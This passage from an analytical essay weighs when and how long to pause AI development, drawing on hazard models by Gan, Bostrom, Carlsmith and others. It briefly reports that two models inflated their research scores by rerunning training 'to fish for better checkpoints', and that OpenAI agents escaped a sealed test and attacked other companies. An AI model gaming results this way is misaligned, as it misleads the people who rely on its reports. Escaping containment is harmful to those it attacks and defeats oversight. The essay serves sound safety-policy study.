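These cases are too few and too different to show how often safety methods generally carry over to newer models. Researchers could estimate this during a pause if they kept access to the best existing models. They could develop methods on small models, then test them without changing them on a series of larger models, up to the most capable. The share of methods that still worked at each step would indicate how much to trust them on the first models after the pause. Without access to the best models, researchers would have to leave out the most informative steps.

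### Whether existing AI could do the research

AI systems could raise e a great deal by doing safety research, because they work fast and companies can run many copies. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are so scarce and slow that solving a hard version of the problem without AI help would require a very long pause. Anthropic's experiment suggests that existing AI can outperform people on a safety problem with a clear score. In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude autonomously train models to do better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear.

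Much safety research has no score to improve, and Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents do that kind of work. They gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers, then asked each paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had already spent months on the questions. One question, about personas, came from the UK AI Security Institute and is safety research. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike the data it was built for.

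Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and internet access. The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, including repairing crashed servers and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven team collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors.

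The agents showed poor judgement. Their first ideas resembled the human authors' early ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers rejected the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when the team gave it the question about tables.

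Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers also disclosed that some of them were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Only one question applies directly to safety research, and the agent failed at it despite having everything it needed. That question is a good test of what agents could do in a pause because it did not require a frontier model to study.

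Owen and Bye of Epoch AI studied a more measurable problem. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique, then compared the results with a recent technique invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, or 15 percent after accounting for how much Sol's technique slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 seemed to remember the human method from their training data, but still fell short of it.

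Sol and Fable 5 also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs to get a better score through random variation, even though their reasoning identified this as misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

The experiment covers only one invention, a capability technique, so it is weak evidence of how good the models' safety ideas would be. The inflated results are more relevant to safety research. Owen and Bye could detect them because they knew what the score should measure and had a human result for comparison. A safety team using agents to look for signs of deception might lack both. Kirgis and colleagues saw no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents gave up attractive claims in favour of negative results, possibly because the agents had no single score to raise.

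For now, agents seem able to take over the engineering in safety research, and whole projects where success is easy to measure, but people still have to choose the questions and check the answers. This reliance on people limits how much agents can raise e. If engineering takes half of researchers' time and agents do it instantly, research would at most double in speed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation already logs 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human work, and that hard-to-automate tasks could hold back progress.

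The limit may move quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found in October 2026 that the best models scored 65 percent on a collection of Epoch AI's own work, which included planning research projects. Researchers could still use these models during a pause, but not their successors. If those successors would soon have made safety research much faster, e is lower. Likewise, q is lower if they would have sped up capability research. If they would have sped up capability research more than safety research, as Cotton-Barratt expects, q falls further than e and a pause looks better.

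### Allowing safety research while blocking capability research

Carlsmith sees the main goal of restraint as allowing alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI. The rules would have to let researchers use models of the relevant capability, with enough computing power to run many copies, while preventing anyone from using the same resources to build something stronger. Governments could avoid this difficulty by stopping all AI development, but they would lose most of the learning the pause was meant to provide.

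Some people accept that drawback because they doubt that alignment research on current kinds of AI can succeed, or fear that it will lead to breakthroughs in AI capabilities. They would use the time to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people could later solve the problem. Carlsmith expects enhancement that relies on changing biological brains to take more than a decade, and thinks that developing safe AI systems to do the research is a better bet.

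Safety and capability research are hard to tell apart because they often involve the same experiments. In Anthropic's study of weak supervision, success meant getting a higher score out of the stronger model, which is also what a company wants when it improves a product. Belrose similarly pointed out that training on human feedback made language models both better behaved and more useful. An inspector might not be able to tell from the code, the chips or the model whether a team was testing a new training method for safety or for capability.

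Restrictions can also block research they were not meant to stop. Kirgis and colleagues were trying to find out how close AI is to automating research, which a government would need to know before deciding on a pause. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

Rules that are too loose would let useful methods spread. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects progress to be slower in a pause. But methods are much harder to monitor than chips, and every safety team with access to the best models could leak those methods.

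Safety research that also advances capability can be worth allowing if it raises e by more than it raises q. Suppose a ban on all experiments with frontier models leaves e at 0.4 and q at 0.3, so a two-year pause gains 2 units of safety knowledge. Allowing alignment experiments raises e to 0.8. If the experiments also raise q to 0.5, the pause gains 6 units, but if they raise it to 0.8, the pause gains nothing. By this standard, reading the internal activity of an existing model is probably easier to justify than developing new ways to train one, because developers can use a new training method in their next model as soon as the pause ends.

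## Counting the risks and costs of waiting

If the learning ratio e exceeds the carry-over share q, a pause leaves researchers with more safety knowledge at later levels of capability. But this comparison leaves out the danger people face during the pause, both from AI systems already in use and from diseases that better AI might have cured. A pause makes people safer only if the added knowledge prevents more risk than the waiting creates.

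### State hazard and step hazard

Gan divides the risk of an AI catastrophe into two kinds. State hazard is the risk per month of having AI of a given capability in use. A deployed model can act against its developers' intentions in any month, so the risk adds up for as long as people use it. Step hazard is the risk of each advance to a more capable system, whose properties nobody knows yet. In Gan's model, it depends on how far developers advance, not how long they take.

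Without any safety research, AI of capability C has a state hazard of h(C) a month and a step hazard of k(C) per unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion:

monthly hazard = [h(C) + k(C) × speed] × e^(−S)

Suppose a level of AI has a state hazard of 1 percent a month, and advancing through it adds a step hazard of 3 percent in total. Developers who take three months face a total hazard of 6 percent, while those who take six months face 9 percent. Going slower therefore adds risk unless people use the extra time to learn something. A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues.

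### How a limit on hazard gives a requirement curve

Gan's requirement curve, R(C) = ln(h(C)/c), gives the safety knowledge needed to keep the state hazard at or below a ceiling of c a month. Its shape depends on how fast the unprotected hazard grows. If it grows exponentially, so that h(C) = a × e^(bC), the logarithm turns the growth into a straight line:

R(C) = ln(a/c) + bC

The safety requirement is convex if the hazard grows faster than exponentially, and fixed if the hazard stops growing. People who disagree about the shape of this requirement therefore disagree about how much more dangerous each new level of AI would be without safety research.

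In the running illustration, suppose that every 10 units of safety knowledge halve the hazard. The linear curve rises by 7 units per level, so each level multiplies the unprotected hazard by about 1.6. Under the convex curve, that hazard grows by a factor of 2.8 from level 10 to level 11 and by a factor of 6.6 from level 19 to level 20.

Gan's scenario covers the takeoff period, with capability indexed from 0 to 1. By Gan's formulas, the unprotected state hazard rises from 0.002 a month at the start to about 0.2 halfway and 2.8 at the end. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1.) With a hazard ceiling of 0.049 a month, the required knowledge is zero at the start, about 1.4 halfway and 4.05 at the end.

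At full speed, the company covers the upper half of the index in the last three months. The safety requirement rises by about 2.7 in that time, while researchers' safety knowledge rises by only 0.25. Even if all computing power went to safety research, their knowledge would rise by only 0.7. These numbers come from Gan's assumptions about how danger grows, so they are not evidence that the real requirement rises this steeply.

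The formula for R(C) covers only state hazard. In the scenario, a company that reaches the last level at full speed also incurs a step hazard equal to the state hazard, so it needs one more halving, for a total of 4.74 halvings. Advancing more slowly could also meet the ceiling, but it would only spread the step hazard over more months and add state hazard.

A monthly ceiling therefore limits the total risk only loosely. A company that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed. The policies that do well in Gan's simulations keep the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time.

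### The value of another month

To find out whether waiting is worthwhile, Gan compares what one more month of pause saves with what it costs. The comparison uses three quantities:

- m is the safety knowledge that researchers gain in the month.
- A is the hazard still ahead, meaning the sum of all the monthly hazards from now until the end of the takeoff period.
- w is the hazard of standing still, meaning the monthly state hazard of the best existing model after the protection that research already provides.

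A small gain in knowledge reduces every later hazard by about the same fraction, m, so it saves m × A. The month itself costs w. The net value is:

v = mA − w

At the start of Gan's scenario, researchers learn 0.086 a month, the hazard ahead is 1.386 and the current model's hazard is 0.002:

v = 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117

A one-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent, and a 12-month pause would lower it to 40 percent. Each additional month helps less as the remaining hazard falls. These figures assume that the company's computing power does not grow during the pause, so it resumes development at the same speed as before.

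The 75 and 40 percent figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project that Gan put into the model. Gan treated the project's regime of risk limits as a 12-month pause, then chose the productivity of safety research that would lower the risk to 40 percent. The model therefore can't confirm that a year's pause would cut the risk this much.

Many people would start with a lower estimate of the risk. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts it at 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and every hazard shrank in proportion, the first month of waiting would lower it by about 0.8 percentage points instead of 3. Waiting would still be worthwhile, because its benefit and its downside would shrink together.

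In this calculation, an early pause reduces risk even if research is very slow. At the start, v is positive if m exceeds w/A, which is 0.0017, about one-fiftieth of the normal learning rate. By month 15, the current model is much more dangerous and less hazard remains ahead, so researchers would have to learn at about 60 percent of their normal speed for another month of pausing to reduce risk. From month 15.9, another month adds risk even if they learn at normal speed.

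The running illustration shows how much risk a late pause can add. Suppose the requirement is fixed at 70 units, the accepted limit is a hazard of 1 percent a month, and each additional 10 units halves the hazard. If developers stop at level 12 with 60 units, the hazard starts at 2 percent a month, falls to 1 percent after a year and reaches 0.5 percent after two. The chance of a catastrophe during those two years is about 23 percent. If developers had stopped just before level 10, where AI is still too weak to cause a catastrophe, researchers could have done the same two years of work without this risk.

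Gan's A counts only the takeoff period, which assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything. If the danger continues after that, safety knowledge protects people for longer and each month of pause is worth more, especially late in takeoff.

### A pause that teaches nothing

In an extreme case that Gan tested, a 12-month pause at the start lowered the risk by 4.7 percentage points, even though safety research never produced any knowledge and computing power kept doubling every six months. Gan rescaled the hazards so that the full-speed risk was still 75 percent. People who worry about an overhang expect a pause to do harm when researchers learn little, because companies will race ahead afterwards with the chips they have accumulated.

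The pause helps because it moves time from dangerous models to a safer one. The company spends a year with its weakest model, which adds only 0.028 to the total hazard. It then resumes with four times as much computing power. Research speed is assumed to grow with the square root of computing power, so the company's research is twice as fast at first. It finishes the takeoff period in about 11 months instead of 18 and avoids a state hazard of 0.201 by spending less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. Step hazard stays the same because the company makes the same advances.

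A later pause reduces the risk after it ends by about as much as an earlier one, but it adds more risk while it lasts because the company is holding a more dangerous model. The two effects cancel for a pause that begins at month 12.8, and pauses that begin later raise the overall risk. A pause at month 15 would raise it by 7.7 points. When Gan doubled the length of the full-speed takeoff period to 36 months, a pause at the start lowered the risk by only 2.3 points.

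The result also depends on Gan's assumption that the hazard is split evenly between state and step hazard. If all the hazard came from advancing, neither waiting nor catching up quickly would change the risk.

This finding does not contradict the rule that e must exceed q, even though e is zero and q is about 0.57 (the company's final delay is 5.2 months after a 12-month pause). The rule concerns knowledge that researchers lose when companies skip months of development, and there is none to lose if research never works.

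Suppose instead that safety research works normally at full speed and after the pause, and only the learning during the pause varies. Applying Gan's equations to a 12-month pause at the start then gives these results:

| Learning during the pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| None (e = 0) | 87% |
| 37 percent of normal speed (e = 0.37) | 75% |
| Normal speed (e = 1) | 52% |
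| About twice normal speed (e = 2.16) | 20% |

The last row is close to Gan's own result for a pause in which the company moves its computing power for capability research to safety. The second row supports the overhang worry, since a year without learning raises the risk by 12 points when research would otherwise have worked. However, researchers need a learning ratio of only 0.37 to break even, compared with the 0.57 required under the simple rule. This is partly because quick catch-up shortens the time spent with dangerous models, and partly because the company has not yet used up the whole overhang when it reaches the earlier levels.

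Growing computing power limits the benefit of the pause. At normal learning speed, the pause leaves a risk of 52 percent, compared with 40 percent if computing power had stood still.

### When faster progress is safer

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue more broadly in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing technology down may increase existential risk. They start from a model in which the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Civilisation has to pass through each level of technology, and the total risk at a level is its yearly hazard multiplied by the years spent there. Faster progress therefore lowers the risk at each level by shortening that time.

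If the hazard eventually falls towards zero quickly enough, moving faster improves the chance of long-term survival. If it doesn't, a catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of speed can't prevent it, although permanently faster progress sometimes can. Stopping progress forever while any hazard remains also makes a catastrophe certain.

They also give a reason to expect the hazard to fall. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have a more valuable future to lose, so they sacrifice more for safety. In one illustration, civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

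However, this argument depends on the assumption that all technologies speed up or slow down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the conclusion can reverse if protection improves over time regardless of how fast the dangerous technology advances. In their example, speeding up only the dangerous technology can make a catastrophe certain where survival had been possible.

An AI pause is meant to stop capability research while safety research continues. The argument for speed is much stronger if safety researchers can learn almost nothing without newer models, but it is a weak objection to a pause if they can keep learning at close to their usual rate.

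The argument also changes if the danger comes from advancing. Suppose the monthly step hazard is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. Faster developers spend fewer months on each advance, so the total hazard per advance is proportional to speed^(ζ−1). Doubling the speed does not change this total if ζ is 1, as in Gan's model. It cuts the total by about 30 percent if ζ is 0.5 and doubles it if ζ is 2.

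A high ζ could reverse Gan's no-learning result. If step hazard rose with the square of speed and nothing else in the scenario changed, the 12-month pause at the start would raise the risk by nearly 3 percentage points instead of lowering it by 4.7. The company would still spend less time with dangerous models, but the added risk from its faster advances would outweigh that benefit.

Nobody has measured ζ for AI. It could be above 1 if auditors can examine only a limited number of models a month, since a faster company would then release more of them unexamined. Safety measures that cover many advances at once favour speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which protects people from risky biology experiments no matter how many are under way.

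### Deaths and disasters outside AI

A pause also exposes people to dangers that safe, advanced AI might have removed. Bostrom models the choice for people alive today as a single launch of superintelligence that they can postpone. The probability that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls by a constant percentage each year. Until then, people die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40, which matches an average of 40 remaining years. After a successful launch, the rate falls to m₁ = 1/1,400. The wait that maximises expected years of life is:

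wait = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, about 0.105 for a fall of 10 percent a year. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. Otherwise, the best wait lasts until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is about 19 percent in this case.

In the model, the best wait is short when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 90 percent a year, the risk soon becomes acceptable, and the best wait is 1.7 years. If it falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it falls by 1 percent a year, launching at once is best, because the first year of waiting would remove only half a percentage point of risk, while about 2.5 percent of people would die during that year.

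The best wait depends on what people value. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, it is 8 months. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the wait lengthens to 2.6 years, according to Bostrom, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait is zero. Old and seriously ill people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy people.

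The death rate matters even more. Bostrom's rate of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average lifespan but greatly overstates how many people die in the next few years. Carlsmith uses the current rate, about 0.75 percent. Using that rate in Bostrom's formula lengthens the 8-month wait to about 11 years. This overcorrects, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it shows that Bostrom's case for only a brief wait depends partly on his simplified death rate.

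### Counting future people

For those who also count future generations, the main risk of waiting is that something else destroys civilisation first. Bostrom leaves this calculation for later work but summarises Binder's simple 2021 rule, under which people should keep waiting as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes.

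The rule follows because the chance of a good future is the probability that civilisation survives the wait multiplied by the probability that it then launches AI safely. A year's delay that lowers the first probability by 0.1 percent and raises the second by 1 percent improves the overall chance.

Carlsmith's estimate of the existential risk from causes other than AI is 0.1 percent a year. If the risk from AI falls by 10 percent a year, Binder's rule says to launch once it is down to about 0.9 percent, compared with 19 percent in Bostrom's model. The table shows the best wait under each approach when the risk from AI starts at 20 percent:

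| Yearly fall in AI risk | Only people alive today (Bostrom's model) | Survival of civilisation (Binder's rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |

The waits in the right-hand column are longer because civilisation's yearly risk is much lower than a person's. Many of today's adults would die during a three-decade wait and lose their chance of a much longer life, but civilisation would face only about a 3 percent risk from other causes. The longest waits depend on safety research continuing to improve at the same rate for decades, which is doubtful if the easiest discoveries come first. The two approaches differ much less when progress is fast, so people who disagree about future generations could still agree on a pause of a year or two.

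The risk from other causes may change during a pause. Carlsmith thinks existing AI could make biological catastrophes more likely by spreading dangerous knowledge, though it could also help people build defences. If the risk rose to 0.5 percent a year, the 29-year wait would shrink to about 14 years.

Superintelligence might also leave some of these dangers in place, at least in its first years. Waiting for it would then do less harm than the rule assumes.

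In Gan's scenario, the harms outside AI from a pause of a few months are small. The first month lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. During that month, about 0.06 percent of people die and civilisation faces a risk of roughly 0.01 percent from other causes. Even if the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 10 percent, the first month lowers it by 0.8 points, more than ten times the share of people who die.

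These costs matter more after a long pause, when there is little risk from AI left to remove. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would keep restrictions until someone can formally prove that further development is safe. If the risk from AI had already fallen to 0.5 percent and was still falling by 10 percent a year, another year of waiting would reduce it by about 0.05 percentage points but add 0.1 points of risk from other causes.

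## Choosing when to start, how long to wait, and whether to stop or slow down

Suppose that a pause has closed the shortfall in safety knowledge and developers want to build stronger systems again. They stay safe at any speed that does not raise the requirement faster than researchers learn:

sustainable speed = safety knowledge gained per year / rise in the requirement per level

In the running example, researchers gain 10 units a year and full speed is 2 levels a year. After the two-year pause that closes the shortfall at level 10, the three requirement curves allow very different speeds:

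| Curve | Sustainable speed at level 10 | Sustainable speed at level 20 | Shortest safe time from level 10 to 20 | Time at full speed that one more year of pausing buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2 levels a year (full speed) | 2 levels a year (full speed) | 5 years | No extra year needed |
| Linear | 1.43 levels a year | 1.43 levels a year | 7 years | 2.5 years |
| Convex | 0.71 levels a year | 0.36 levels a year | 21 years | About half a year |

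An extra year of pausing gives researchers a surplus of 10 units. Under the linear curve, full-speed development raises the requirement by 14 units a year while researchers learn 10, so the surplus lasts 2.5 years. Under the convex curve, the requirement rises by about 31 units in the first year after level 10, so the surplus lasts six months. At level 20, the same surplus would last less than three months.

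One pause is therefore enough if the requirement stops rising or rises no faster than researchers learn. It is also enough if the danger ends at a known level, because developers can then do all their waiting in advance. If that level were 20, they would wait four years under the linear curve or 18 under the convex one. If the requirement keeps rising steeply and nobody knows where the danger ends, a lasting limit on the pace of development is needed.

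### Stopping or slowing down

Under the linear curve, developers can pause for four years and then go at full speed, or pause for two years and then advance at 1.43 levels a year. Either way they reach level 20 in year 14, when researchers have the 140 units they need, but the risk along the way differs. Suppose that AI which just meets the requirement has a state hazard of 1 percent a month, and that each 10 units of surplus knowledge halve this hazard. The developers who slow down spend seven years at 1 percent a month, which gives a 57 percent chance of catastrophe. Those who pause for four years enter the dangerous levels with a surplus of 20 units and cross them in five years, which gives a 28 percent chance.

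The contrast is similar in Gan's extreme case, where safety research produces nothing. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk. But a slowdown that cuts capability research from 50 percent of computing power to 7.7 percent makes the takeoff period 12 months longer. This raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends more time at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones.

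A slowdown has two possible advantages that these calculations leave out. First, researchers keep getting new models to study, whereas a pause could slow their learning. If they learned at 60 percent of their normal speed during the last two years of the four-year pause, they would gain 12 units instead of 20 and be 8 units short at level 20. Second, slower, steady progress may be safer than faster progress. If step hazard per year rises with the square of speed, covering the same number of levels at 2 a year causes 40 percent more total hazard than at 1.43 a year.

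Some people argued for a slowdown in 2026 for a more practical reason: nobody has to decide when a pause should start or end. In one version, developers would slow down as soon as possible, taking five to ten years to make as much progress as they made in 2025, and keep that pace until superintelligence arrived. Critics reply that the right speed is as hard to choose as the right dates, and that people who don't know when it is safe to end a pause also don't know whether it is safe to keep advancing slowly. A pause is also simpler for governments to enforce, and if researchers turn out to need stronger models, developers can end it and continue slowly.

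The critics are right that the case for a slowdown still depends on the requirement curve. In the running example, a fifth of full speed is 0.4 levels a year, so developers would take 25 years to get from level 10 to level 20. That is close to the 21 years the convex curve requires, but 18 years longer than necessary under the linear curve and 20 years longer under the fixed one. A slowdown is also a risky way to close an existing shortfall. If developers reached level 10 in year 5 and then slowed to 0.4 levels a year, the shortfall would last 2.8 years under the linear curve and 5.2 years under the convex one, with dangerous AI in use throughout.

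In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith suggests a way to avoid choosing either a date or a speed. It is modeled on a "responsible scaling policy", under which a company must meet set safety standards before each step up in capability. In the running example, developers could start on a new level only if researchers would know enough by the time the developers finished it. Under the fixed curve, developers would never have to stop again after level 10. Under the linear curve, they would pause for about 2.4 months before each level. Under the convex curve, they would pause for about a year before level 11 and for more than two years before level 20.

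People who disagree about the curve could all accept this rule, since it produces whatever delay is necessary. But it requires someone to estimate the requirement for a system that nobody has built, and the evidence for such estimates is poor. Carlsmith adds that the standards may have to change if the restraint is imperfect and unapproved projects are catching up. A careful developer who waits to meet a very strict standard could lose the lead to a careless one.

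### The case for pausing late

Safety research may become much more productive once researchers have a very capable system to study. Bostrom builds this into a model with two phases, divided by the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Bostrom does not define precisely. Before AGI, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, and in most of the scenarios they reduce the risk of a catastrophic launch by 5 or 10 percent a year. Once AGI exists but developers have not yet deployed it widely, researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls at these rates:

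- 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months
- 25 percent a year for the next year
- 5 or 10 percent a year for the following five years
- 2 percent a year after that

At these rates, safety research removes nearly half the risk in the first 1.3 years. If progress then slows to 5 percent a year, it removes less than a quarter of the remaining risk over the next five years. The best pause is therefore usually short. If AGI is five years away and safety research reduces the risk by 5 percent a year until then, the best pause after AGI arrives is about 9 months for a starting risk of 20 percent, 1.3 years for 50 percent and 2.2 years for 80 percent. In many scenarios, the best pause ends exactly when a period of faster progress ends.

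If developers can also choose how soon AGI arrives, Bostrom often finds it best for people alive today to hurry toward AGI and then pause before deploying it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year until then. The best plan is to build AGI immediately if possible, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. At Bostrom's rates, the risk at launch would be about 10.5 percent. If developers let the five years pass and then took the best pause, of 3.6 months, it would be about 8.2 percent. Hurrying therefore makes the launch slightly more dangerous, but people alive today gain because better medicine arrives four years sooner.

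Bostrom also assumes that all the risk of losing control of AGI comes at launch, so studying an undeployed system adds none. That assumption is hard to accept after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed test and attacked other companies. Bostrom accounts for other new dangers, such as AI-designed bioweapons, by doubling the general death rate once AGI exists, which shortens the 9-month pause to 3.6 months.

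The AI Futures Project also thinks that extra time is most valuable late in the takeoff period, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI systems can help more with alignment and governance. The group sees a weakness in rules that hold capability research to a constant share of computing power, because most of the extra time comes at fairly low levels of capability.

But the group is confident that even a late start to strong restraint should come by about the time AI fully automates software engineering, which is when the takeoff period begins. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think starting strong restraint today would be clearly good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. All of them want governments to try out a moderate version immediately.

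One of their reasons for beginning early is that a plan to wait for the milestone could fail. The government might change its mind, or AI might have passed more dangerous milestones by the time people agreed that it had passed this one. Early restraint would also set a precedent and give people practice. But early restraint delays the start of takeoff more than it lengthens takeoff. It could also use up some of the US lead over China, unless US companies spent the time making their models harder to steal.

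### The case for pausing early

Waiting is safest while the best existing model is weak, and knowledge gained early can protect people throughout later development. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the hazard from full-speed development comes in the last three months of takeoff, when pausing barely helps. Waiting another month adds risk from month 14.8 if the company uses all its computing power to serve customers during the pause, and from month 16.7 if it moves its capability research computing power to safety research.

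Gan then tested whether improvements in safety research could make it better to pause later. The company pauses for 12 months and moves its computing power from capabilities to safety, which makes researchers learn about twice as fast as usual. It then develops AI at the same pace as it would have without the pause. Gan varied how productive safety research becomes by the end of takeoff and how much of the knowledge gained at the start is still useful by then. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent in every case.

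| Research productivity at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Fall in risk if it starts at the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
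| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Starting the pause much later is best only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. If knowledge lasts, a pause at month 0 removes about 89 percent of all later hazard, so waiting for more productive research gains little. If half the knowledge fades, the same pause removes only about 67 percent of the hazard at the final level.

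By Gan's formulas, capability has risen only 18 percent of the way through its range by month 9.2, and research is just 22 percent more productive than at the start, though its productivity will eventually triple. But findings made at that point are also followed by less development that could make them outdated. Together, these two effects let the later pause remove about 79 percent of the hazard at the final level, enough to make up for the greater danger of waiting and the lack of protection in the first nine months.

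In this scenario, starting a pause too late is worse than starting too early. If productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, pausing at month 0 leaves the risk about 3 percentage points higher than the best start would. If productivity stays constant and knowledge lasts, Gan's equations imply that pausing at month 9.2 leaves a risk of about 24 percent, versus 15 percent for a pause at month 0.

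Bostrom assumes a far larger improvement in research than Gan does. In Bostrom's model, safety research in the first months after AGI arrives reduces risk 11 times as fast as research that removes 10 percent of the risk a year. If researchers could expect a jump like that, and could study the system without much danger, the case for saving a pause until then would be much stronger. Nobody has measured how the productivity of safety research changes with capability, or how quickly its results become outdated.

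A limit on monthly hazard can force a later start than the one that minimises total risk. Suppose that productivity triples, half the knowledge fades and the government allows a hazard of at most 0.15 a month. Only 12-month pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 stay within this limit every month. Earlier pauses don't produce enough lasting knowledge to keep the final models within the limit, and later ones begin after the company has broken it. The best permitted start, at month 13.5, lowers total risk by 43.2 points, compared with 47.9 points for the best start without the limit, at month 9.2.

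The choice between an early and a late pause matters most when only one is possible. Gan limits the delay to 12 months because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped. The group thinks an international agreement could allow a delay of years, perhaps decades, which would leave time for both an early pause and a later one.

### How a pause can backfire

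Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. Several concern timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If people ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, later warnings may lose credibility. A pause also prolongs the dangers from existing AI and from other sources, can build up an overhang, and might become permanent.

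Other harms come from development moving elsewhere. Less careful companies or less cooperative countries could take over the work, and countries that signed an agreement could cheat secretly or accuse one another of cheating. An exemption for national security could shift AI into military programmes, which would have less public oversight and a higher risk of a coup.

The remaining items are mostly political. Regulators might impose paperwork that displaces real safety work, or governments might build an enforcement system that makes society more authoritarian. A pause could cause a recession and make people see the world as a struggle over limited resources. A campaign for a pause could radicalise some of its supporters, provoke AI companies into playing down the risks and marginalising safety researchers, or intensify competition between countries by drawing attention to AI's importance.

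Bostrom gives no probabilities for these and acknowledges that even a failed campaign could do some good, for instance by attracting money to safety research. The danger of pausing too early was probably greater in 2023 than it is now, after the incidents and the employees' open letter of July 2026.

A pause could become permanent if people keep preferring to wait a little longer each time the date for resuming arrives. The people in charge may also be mostly healthy and not very old, so they can wait for decades, and by then their successors will have their own reasons for delay. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single country or an international body controlled the timing.

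How long a pause lasts therefore depends partly on who imposes it. A leading company that pauses to use its lead for safety work has to end the pause when a competitor catches up, which at present would take only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but may stay in place after it has served its purpose. A strictly enforced worldwide ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

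### When to end a pause

A pause should continue as long as another month removes more risk than it adds. In Gan's model, the risks from AI alone are never a reason to end a worthwhile pause. As researchers learn, the danger of waiting and the danger ahead shrink in the same proportion, so if the first month lowers the total risk, every later month does too. Ending the pause has to be justified by other factors, such as slower research, deaths and disasters from causes other than AI, or a rival who is catching up.

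About 0.06 percent of people die each month, so a simple rule for people alive today would be to resume development once another month of pausing lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than 0.06 percentage points. If the pause began at the start of Gan's scenario, with learning at its normal speed and computing power held constant, this rule would end it after about five years, when the remaining risk would have fallen from 75 percent to about 0.7 percent. If the speed of learning instead halved every year, the rule would end the pause after a little over four years, with a remaining risk of about 29 percent.

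In the second case, the rule ends the pause because research has nearly stalled, but going back to full speed would be reckless. It might be better to build one slightly stronger model, let researchers study it, and stop again. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the model would speed up their learning and how dangerous it would be to have.

People can also use test results to decide how long to pause. Bostrom models a case in which nobody knows how dangerous a new AGI is, and its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Each time safety work lowers the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They then decide whether to launch or keep working.

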